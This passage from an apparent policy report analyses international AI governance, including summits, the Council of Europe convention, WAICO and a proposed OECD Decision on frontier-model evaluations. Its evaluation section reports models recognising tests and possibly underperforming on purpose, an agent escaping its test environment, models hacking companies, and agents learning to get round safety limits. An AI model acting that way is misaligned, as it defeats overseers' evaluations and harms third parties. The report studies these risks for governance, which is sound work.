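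In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further than the governments by promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set out in those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved. Even so, a promise to stay below a threshold does little to constrain a company that has not defined the threshold clearly.

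The Paris summit of February 2025 produced the best-known refusals. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Natorski attributes both refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. But the British government said at the time that it refused because the text was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. The two governments may therefore have refused for nearly opposite reasons.

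The United States and Britain rejoined a year later, in February 2026, when more than 80 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. It dealt largely with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and relied on voluntary initiatives. Between Bletchley and New Delhi the number of signers roughly tripled, while attention moved away from catastrophic risks. This is consistent with governments signing more readily when a text asks less of them, though the hosts also had different priorities, with Britain focused on safety and India on development.

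The summits also led to a network of government institutes that evaluate AI models. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States and Britain are members, but China is not. Members have jointly tested the same models to find out how much results depend on language and method. The network does not set a standard that models must pass, and it cannot make a company submit a model. But its work resembles the early stages of the OECD's chemical testing system, since governments cannot safely accept one another's results until they agree on how to produce them.

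### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly includes countries that the OECD and the G7 leave out. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Each country then helped lead its own group of supporters, with about 70 states in the US group and about 80 in the Chinese group, so their rivalry continued despite agreement on the texts.

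In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss that evidence and compare their approaches. Neither body can impose a duty on a state or a company. The Assembly did vote when it appointed the experts in February 2026, and the list passed 117 to 2, with the United States voting against it. If the Assembly had required consensus, the US objection could have left the panel without members.

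The panel's report of 21 September 2026 examined the Hugging Face attack. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the experts warned that agents may learn to recognise their developers' safety limits and find ways around them, but did not predict a severe loss of control. They recommended several layers of protection, including limits on agents' tools, records of their activity and a way to cut them off. The panel has no power to make this advice binding, though a treaty could.

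On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. The OECD's mostly like-minded members took about a year to agree on broad principles that created no legal duties, while the UN has 193 members. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep pressing countries to develop the framework.

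### The leaders' call and the Paris Call

Some governments have tried to move faster in smaller groups. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signers included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign on the first day.

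The leaders' wording was more cautious than the report in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) that they had urged binding safety measures. They called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also called on UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

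At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued against starting with an elaborate institution. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, Wong proposed that willing countries first agree on categories of AI incident and on how to exchange reports securely, much as aviation authorities share lessons from near misses. Participation would be voluntary. This modest start would give states something they could use and later make compulsory.

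France organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed the September call. Britain, China, Japan and the United States did not sign. The British and Japanese leaders and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the video meeting, according to the news site Arab 48.

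Much of the Paris Call's value came from the ten companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories support independent evaluations, shared warnings about serious incidents and publishing non-sensitive test results. Under the call, developers should also disclose known risks and be able to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports CeSIA's criticism that the text is too weak. Its commitment to outside testing applies only "where appropriate", and it contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no penalties.

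The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a text on AI would have a wider reach if members could agree on one.

| Text or body | Who decides, and how | Who has accepted | What they promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | OECD Council, by consensus | 47 adherents in 2024 | Best efforts to follow broad principles | A committee, at intervals of up to ten years |
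| Global Partnership on AI | Members, by consensus | 44 countries | To adhere to the Recommendation and supply experts | Members, when a country applies |
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments, by agreement | Companies that choose to apply it; 60 reports so far | Eleven actions on risk and transparency | Nobody verifies the reports |
| Seoul company commitments | Each company, by signing | Sixteen companies at first | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | Outside researchers, unofficially |
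| Summit declarations | Host drafts, governments sign | 28 countries at Bletchley, over 80 in New Delhi | Cooperation and voluntary initiatives | Nobody |
| Network of institutes | Members, by agreement | Nine countries and the EU at the start | Joint work on testing | Members compare results |
| UN panel and Dialogue | General Assembly, without a vote in 2025 | Open to all UN members | Annual evidence and discussion | No commitments to check |
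| Paris Call | Each state or company, by signing | Six states and ten companies | Outside testing, incident warnings, shutdown mechanisms | No system for checking the signers |

### What soft law can do for AI

Soft law has been quick to revise. The OECD committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. Technical amendments to the shipping convention have taken far longer. The OECD could move quickly partly because no parliament had to ratify the change. The new definition also influenced the EU, which used very similar wording in its binding AI Act.

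Companies can also take part directly. OpenAI cannot become a party to an ordinary treaty, but it can sign the Paris Call and publish a report under the Hiroshima code. This brings in the organisations that know most about the models, but they choose which promises to make and how much to disclose, and a company with something to hide can stay away.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a legal obligation has limited the practical effect of these instruments. It notes that 193 countries have accepted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI, but each applies it voluntarily. This is a fair criticism of these texts, but legal status is only part of the problem. The Financial Action Task Force's standards are not binding either, but governments have a reason to comply because its assessors evaluate them and banks heed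 the assessments. The AI texts have no comparable assessors, and a company or government that ignores them has little to lose.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could help change this without a treaty by considering a company's Hiroshima report when they award contracts, partnerships or funding. Developers would then have a commercial reason to report and to improve their practices. But buyers would first need some assurance that the answers were true, or they would reward companies for writing good reports rather than for having good practices.

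## Two AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have signed two treaties devoted to AI since 2024. A Council of Europe convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies and companies develop or use AI. A treaty that China promoted sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Both are opt-in, since each binds only the states that ratify it.

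### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces the convention's text and the declarations the EU would make on joining.

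The convention often requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures for purposes such as transparency, accountability, equality or privacy. Some of these duties are fairly concrete. For example, if a benefits office rejects a claim on the advice of an AI system that can significantly affect human rights, the claimant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to.

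Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention comes closest to a safety standard for frontier models. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The convention does not specify a test, a pass mark or a capability level at which extra precautions begin. Parties must also assess whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but may decide against it.

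Suppose one party makes developers test every frontier model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, while another only makes employers check recruitment software for bias. Both could claim to require testing where appropriate. A critic could reasonably argue that the second party has neglected the right to life, since article 16 requires parties to consider how severe and how likely a harm is, but no court or committee under the convention could give a binding ruling.

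The duty to supervise is firmer. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. Like the national contact points that OECD Decisions require, such a body could be useful even if the rules it applies are vague. A country that has hired people who understand AI systems would be better prepared to apply a stricter standard later.

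### The choice over private companies

Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, article 3 lets a party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those companies create. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Journalists reported during the negotiations that the United States wanted countries to be able to leave private companies out, and the final wording looks like a compromise.

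Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so this choice largely determines how much the convention can affect those models. A party that extends the obligations to companies has to regulate how developers manage risks, keep records and handle complaints. A party that prefers other measures must still address the risks, but might try to do so with guidance, existing consumer law and a voluntary code.

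Parties can also amend their declarations at any time. A new government could therefore replace legal rules for companies with milder measures without leaving the convention or giving notice. Other governments could object that the new measures were inadequate, but they would have to persuade that government to change them.

The EU's proposed declaration would use the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, to apply the convention's obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The convention would therefore require little new of the EU. It might make the AI Act somewhat harder to weaken, because European legislators would have to keep enough of it to honour the treaty. The AI Act sets a threshold for the most capable models, based on the computing power used to train them, but other parties to the convention do not have to adopt the same threshold.

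The convention permits only one reservation, under which federal states may limit their obligations to fit the division of powers in their constitutions. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would still apply to the federal government, but on matters within the powers of California or New York, it would only have to tell the state authorities about the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

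### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A model that a company adapts for an intelligence agency would probably be exempt, even though the convention would cover the same model in a hospital. The exemption depends on an activity's purpose and has no list of qualifying systems, so a government that regards its leading AI company as a strategic asset could interpret it broadly.

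Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is mostly exempt too. This is a serious gap for frontier models, which can be dangerous before release if someone steals the weights or if the model attacks outside computers during a test. The convention does cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model could break into a real hospital's network would presumably qualify, but a training run on isolated machines probably would not. It is unclear whether a developer has made a model "available for use" once its own staff use it.

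One duty does apply to research. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. This duty could become a basis for sharing reports of serious incidents, but it currently has no deadline, common format or definition of an incident.

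### Reports, disputes and amendments

The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and addresses the risks from private companies. The Conference decides what form the reports take. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months after the convention enters into force, so a single party could resist strict reviews at that stage.

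The convention has no penalty for a poor report and no compulsory country examinations like those the OECD's Working Group on Bribery conducts. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means that both accept. A party can leave by giving notice, which takes effect only three to four months later, on the first day of a month.

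Amending the convention to add a threshold for frontier models would be very difficult. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, would have to approve the amendment. Every party would then have to accept it, so a single party could block the change for everyone by not replying.

Supporters of stricter rules would do better to write a separate agreement. The convention's preamble refers to future instruments on specific issues, and article 27 allows parties to make their own arrangements on the same subject if these are consistent with the convention's purpose. A protocol on frontier models could bind the willing parties without giving the others a veto over its obligations.

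China would find it hard to join the convention. It does not belong to the Council of Europe and did not take part in drafting the text, so it would need an invitation. The Council can issue one only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents.

### Signed by many, but not yet in force

The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and the EU. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and that none had ratified. The number of signatures is low partly because the EU can bind all 27 of its members by signing once.

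The EU appears to be further along than that account suggests. According to the Council of the European Union, the EU signed the convention in September 2024 "subject to its conclusion at a later date", and the Commission proposed concluding it in June 2025. On the Council of Europe's website, a Bulgarian translation of the convention carries a 2026 number from the EU's Official Journal, where the EU publishes treaties it has decided to join. These facts do not contradict Magliveras, because a decision to join is an internal step and the EU becomes a party only when it deposits a formal document with the Council of Europe.

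The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Ratification by the EU would count toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. If the EU's 27 members leave ratification to the EU, the three must come from the Council's other nineteen members, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the fifth signatory ratifies it. To be in force on 1 December 2026, it would have needed its fifth ratification by 31 August. If Magliveras was correct that no signatory had ratified it as of that August, five governments would have had to do so within weeks. The convention was therefore almost certainly not in force in early December, although individual signatories may have ratified it since August.

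The timetable is slow even if ratifications come soon. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027. The first reports would be due two years later, almost five years after the signing in Vilnius.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the signatories. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister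 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

The United States is not a founder of WAICO, so neither treaty includes both frontier states. Membership overlaps a little elsewhere. Georgia has signed both treaties, and Serbia is both a Council of Europe member and a WAICO founder.

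WAICO's agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China was the first country to approve it; its legislature did so on 6 November, Xinhua reported. The Russian government followed on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary, according to the broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that both the Russian decree and the agreement took effect on 26 November. That date probably applies only to the decree, because the agreement would have needed a third state, and the Russian and Chinese reports mention none.

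Delegates have begun to meet anyway, and Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing in November. If a third ratification was still missing then, the summit was a preparatory meeting that could not yet take decisions under the agreement.

A low threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but possibly with very few members. Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members would hardly be multilateral, and that WAICO's future would be in doubt if few others followed. Thirty-eight signatures make that outcome less likely, though signing requires much less of a government than ratifying and paying an annual contribution.

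A state can withdraw from WAICO by giving at least a year's notice, roughly three times what the Council of Europe convention requires, but it must still settle what it owes. New members need only the approval of WAICO's Council, and the agreement sets no criteria for admission. If the ordinary voting rule applies to applications, no single member could block one.

### How few votes could carry a decision

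WAICO has two organs, a Secretariat and a Council in which every member sits. The Council needs at least two-thirds of all members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Magliveras calculates that any thirteen members could carry a decision in an organisation of 29, but the correct figure is fourteen. The quorum is two-thirds of the 29 members, or 19.3, which rounds up to twenty. A decision then needs two-thirds of those twenty, or 13.3, which rounds up to fourteen.

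Abstentions further lower the number of votes needed if the Council follows the usual practice of treating abstainers as present but not voting. Under that practice, if twenty members attend and five abstain, fifteen votes remain and ten in favour are enough. The Council's rules of procedure will have to settle how abstentions count.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if everyone at a bare quorum votes | Votes needed if some abstain |
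|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1, if one abstains |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 10, if five abstain |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 14, if five abstain |

Magliveras also argues that in an organisation with three members, a quorum of two could take a decision with only one vote in favour. This could happen only if the other member present abstained, because a vote against would leave the proposal with half the votes and it would fail.

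These minimums apply to a thinly attended meeting. If all 38 founding members belonged to WAICO, attended and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, and 13 opponents could block it. China has one vote, like every other member, so it could be outvoted. But as the host government and the group's strongest AI power, it will probably have far more influence than one vote would give it.

### Whether Council decisions bind the members

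Low voting thresholds matter much more if the Council can impose duties. In the example with five abstentions, ten of the 29 members vote yes, five vote no, five abstain and nine are absent. If the decision bound all members, ten governments would have imposed duties on the other nineteen. Under the OECD's rule, the five opponents could have blocked the decision, and the five abstainers would not have been bound by it.

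Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article and describes no provision that makes Council decisions binding on members or exempts a member that votes no. An international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, expressly or by clear implication. If the agreement doesn't make Council decisions binding, the Council probably cannot order a government to regulate its AI companies, whether that government voted yes or no.

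Under article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for post. A member that voted against the budget would almost certainly still have to pay, since an organisation could not function if each member chose how much to pay. Decisions on staff, procedure and subsidiary bodies would normally apply to every member for the same reason.

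This distinction helps explain why dozens of governments accepted a fallback vote. A member loses little if it is outvoted on a training programme or a recommendation. If the Council later claimed the power to make binding safety rules, some members, possibly including China, would have good reason to question the voting rule.

The agreement also lets WAICO accept money from companies, individuals and other outside sources if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. If WAICO began writing standards for AI developers, it would have to decide whether those developers could help pay for the work.

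### A regulator or a development agency

Magliveras believes that WAICO could produce "hard law", meaning rules that bind states. Magliveras argues that the United Nations' AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. WAICO could fill this gap by adopting legally binding principles and guidelines, without a further treaty. The UN might then invite WAICO into its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. If the UN's scientific panel were ever asked to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's rules could become one of the foundations for that instrument.

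The claim that no further treaty would be necessary is weakly supported, because Magliveras cites no article that gives the Council this power. Articles 2 and 3 provide the best support, since they include addressing AI risks collectively and aligning "governance rules and technical standards". But the same passage also lists building consensus, promoting interoperability and sharing best practices, which are forms of coordination. The UN panel's current mandate is also to assess evidence, not to draft law.

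WAICO's promoters mostly describe it as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building skills and encouraging open-source development. In November China's foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. At the Beijing meeting Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power. It also proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea.

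Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains why this appeals to developing countries. A few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data and models, so the rest may remain customers and follow rules that others write. Yao recommends helping developing countries build their own data centres, train specialists, create models for neglected languages and develop tools for evaluating safety. Malaysia already has AI infrastructure that runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Yao's account is close to the Chinese government's own, but the shortages it describes are real, and they give governments a reason to join that is unrelated to regulation.

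The evidence therefore suggests that WAICO will mainly promote development, at least in its early years, though it could also work on safety. Kenya and South Africa, both original signatories, also signed the leaders' call of September 2026 for mandatory testing before deployment, so some members want more than access to technology. Training evaluators in countries that have none would be useful capacity building, and members would agree to it much more easily than to a limit on Chinese developers.

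WAICO could also offer computing power or technical help only to members that met a safety standard. Magliveras describes no such condition in the agreement. Access to models whose weights Chinese companies already publish would be a weak incentive, since anyone can download them without joining. Computing power would work better, because a supplier can refuse it to a particular country.

Article 3 of the founding agreement confines WAICO to civilian uses of AI. An Iranian official at the Beijing meeting urged governments to counter the military use of AI, but WAICO has no role in that under the agreement. The Council of Europe convention also excludes national defence, so neither treaty would govern a frontier model that an army uses in combat.

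## Can this design produce binding safety standards for frontier models?

Neither of the two AI treaties sets a test that a frontier model must pass. An opt-in body such as the OECD could produce a binding safety standard only if six things were true:

1. States that dislike the text will abstain instead of blocking it.
2. The frontier states will adopt it.
3. The text will be precise enough for a state to breach it.
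4. Adopters will turn it into duties on companies.
5. Other states can detect a breach.
6. A breach will cost more than compliance.

All six premises must hold for the argument to succeed, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of succeeding. The premises are easier to judge for a particular text than in general, and the most promising text would copy the OECD's rules on chemical test data.

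### A Decision on accepting evaluations

An evaluation of a frontier model measures what the model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. Suppose the OECD drafted a Decision with four main duties:

- Regulators in each adopting country accept the results of an evaluation from any other adopting country, if an inspected evaluator followed the common method. They do not make the developer repeat it.
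- Each country that hosts evaluators inspects them, and lets teams from other adopters review its inspections.
- Evaluators keep full records of their work, and the host country checks those records when another adopter has good reason to doubt a result.
- An adopter that learns of a serious incident involving an evaluated model warns the others within 72 hours.

The Decision would not oblige anyone to evaluate a model, set a pass mark or limit training. It would not cover military models or models that a company uses only internally. Regulators would draw their own conclusions from the shared results, so one country could allow a model that another kept off its market.

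Developers would use such a system only if some regulator required or rewarded an evaluation, as the European Union now does. Twenty-two EU states are OECD members but the EU itself is not, and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly. The Decision would therefore need a way for the EU to take on the duties too.

### States that might block it

A state that stayed outside this Decision would lose little. Its evaluators' reports would not count abroad, but it could join later. By the earlier calculation, a state abstains when blocking would harm it more than the others' commitments would, so a state that didn't want to join would probably abstain rather than block.

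American officials could see the common method as foreign approval for testing American models and a first step towards compulsory tests. But American companies already have to meet European requirements, and the Decision would let them do the work once for several markets. If four regulators each wanted three weeks with a model, one after another, a single accepted evaluation would save a developer nine weeks. The benefit is smaller today because few governments require such tests.

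American politicians have also shown some interest in writing standards with allies. A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would have had federal agencies form coalitions with like-minded governments, expressly excluding China, to promote American standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The OECD would be an obvious place for such a coalition.

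Supporters could lose this advantage if the Decision also required adopters to make every developer pass an evaluation before release. That requirement would impose costs on American companies even if the United States abstained, which would give Washington a much stronger reason to block the Decision. Objectors will therefore probably abstain on a Decision about accepting evaluations, but it is doubtful that they would abstain on one that makes evaluations compulsory.

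### American and Chinese adoption

The current American government prefers commitments that are not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

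Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts an uphill battle, although some Republicans may help. In any case, the administration, not Congress, would speak for the United States in the OECD Council.

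The same administration has intervened when it saw a security threat. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it imposed export controls in June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls at the end of the month. This suggests that the administration objects less to controlling models than to accepting rules about how it does so. A commitment that left it free to judge every model for itself would be easier for it to accept than one that set a pass mark.

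China would have to join as a non-member, as Brazil and India did in the chemicals system, and it might distrust a method written by its rivals. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. Accepting test results would require far less of China than the Baruch Plan would have required of the Soviet Union, but China could be similarly suspicious.

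The Decision could still reach American models if the United States abstained, because acceptance depends on where the evaluator works rather than where the developer is based. An American company could take its model to an inspected evaluator in Britain, and regulators in the EU and Japan would accept the report. But the company would have to volunteer, and would do so only for models it wanted to sell. The premise that the frontier states will adopt is false for now. This only partly weakens a Decision on accepting evaluations, but it would defeat a standard that had to govern how companies train their models.

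### What evaluators can measure

It is easy to tell whether a regulator has accepted a result by checking whether it made the developer repeat the tests, but much harder to tell whether the evaluator followed a sound method. Two competent AI evaluators, unlike two chemical laboratories, may get different results from the same guideline, because a model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it is allowed.

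Suppose a model can break into a test network in 5 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will most likely report that the model cannot do it, while one who tries 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one success. A shared testing method would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether the developer's safeguards are on or off.

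Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time. Human judges managed about 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in roughly 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

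A good result can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it detected the test. The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. To measure an ability, evaluators can train a model to perform as well as it can and give it every useful tool, although it might still underperform on purpose. They have no equally good way to find out how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed. It would be best for a first common method to cover dangerous abilities and require evaluators to report any sign that the model recognised the test.

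Some rules for evaluators, such as those on isolating test environments, are much easier to make precise. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An inspector can check whether a test environment is isolated, who controls its connections and whether the records are complete, even if the meaning of a test score is unclear.

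Secrecy is another obstacle to a common method. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a June 2026 US executive order asked agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a published test can leak into a model's training data or help an attacker. Adopters could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, but inspectors from other countries would need to see the questions, and a government that regards them as military secrets may refuse to share them.

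It is also unclear whether there should be a single testing method. The original FRONTIER Act would have set one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and let licensed organisations compete over how to test for it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, argues that fixed rules would fall behind the science. That is a fair objection to writing test questions into a treaty, but if each organisation chooses its own method, a foreign regulator cannot easily tell whether two reports deserve equal trust. To address this, the Decision could approve several methods and let a technical committee replace them.

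The text can thus specify precisely how evaluators work and how regulators treat their reports, but not yet how much risk is acceptable. A binding pass mark would therefore either be arbitrary or leave each government to interpret it.

### National laws that could carry the duties

An OECD Decision binds governments, so its effect on developers would depend on national law. The EU has gone furthest in regulating developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists four extra duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and calls for outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

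The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and it can restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 29 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

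The office could probably start accepting reports from inspected foreign evaluators without a major change in the law, because the Act does not say who must do the testing. It may also welcome the help, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

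Of the three American states with laws on frontier models, only Illinois requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring it but dropped the idea. Their final laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

The laws also cover different models. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, while California's and New York's laws begin at 10²⁶ and apply in full only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two. CSIS concludes from those figures that the California and New York thresholds would cover only OpenAI and xAI. Public estimates of training compute are incomplete, so the real number may differ. A common method would need its own criteria for which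 models it covers, ideally based on their abilities as well as training compute.

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard required at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable and the model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. But the tests concentrate on content, including political content, and the law exempts systems not offered to the public. China therefore has the administrative capacity for compulsory testing, but has mostly used it for other risks.

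| Law or bill | Models or services covered | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Expected under the voluntary code, with exceptions | The AI Office can restrict access |
| California and New York laws | Above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with high revenue | Optional, but developers must disclose its use | No shutdown power |
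| China's measures of 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Assessment and registration for services that can influence opinion | Regulators can suspend a service |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Independent organisations | No release without a licence |
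| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Frontier models | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models |

The bills before Congress would each give American evaluators a legal role. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would require developers to meet safety standards set by the government and make them liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The act would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The independent testers in MONITOR and FRONTIER would fit more easily into a system of inspected evaluators than the SAFE AI Act's government staff would.

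Without one of these laws, American adoption would change little, because no federal regulator would require evaluations, so none could accept foreign ones in their place. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would not apply until December 2028. The premise about national duties holds for the EU, could hold for China if its government chose, and depends on legislation in the United States.

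### Detecting a breach

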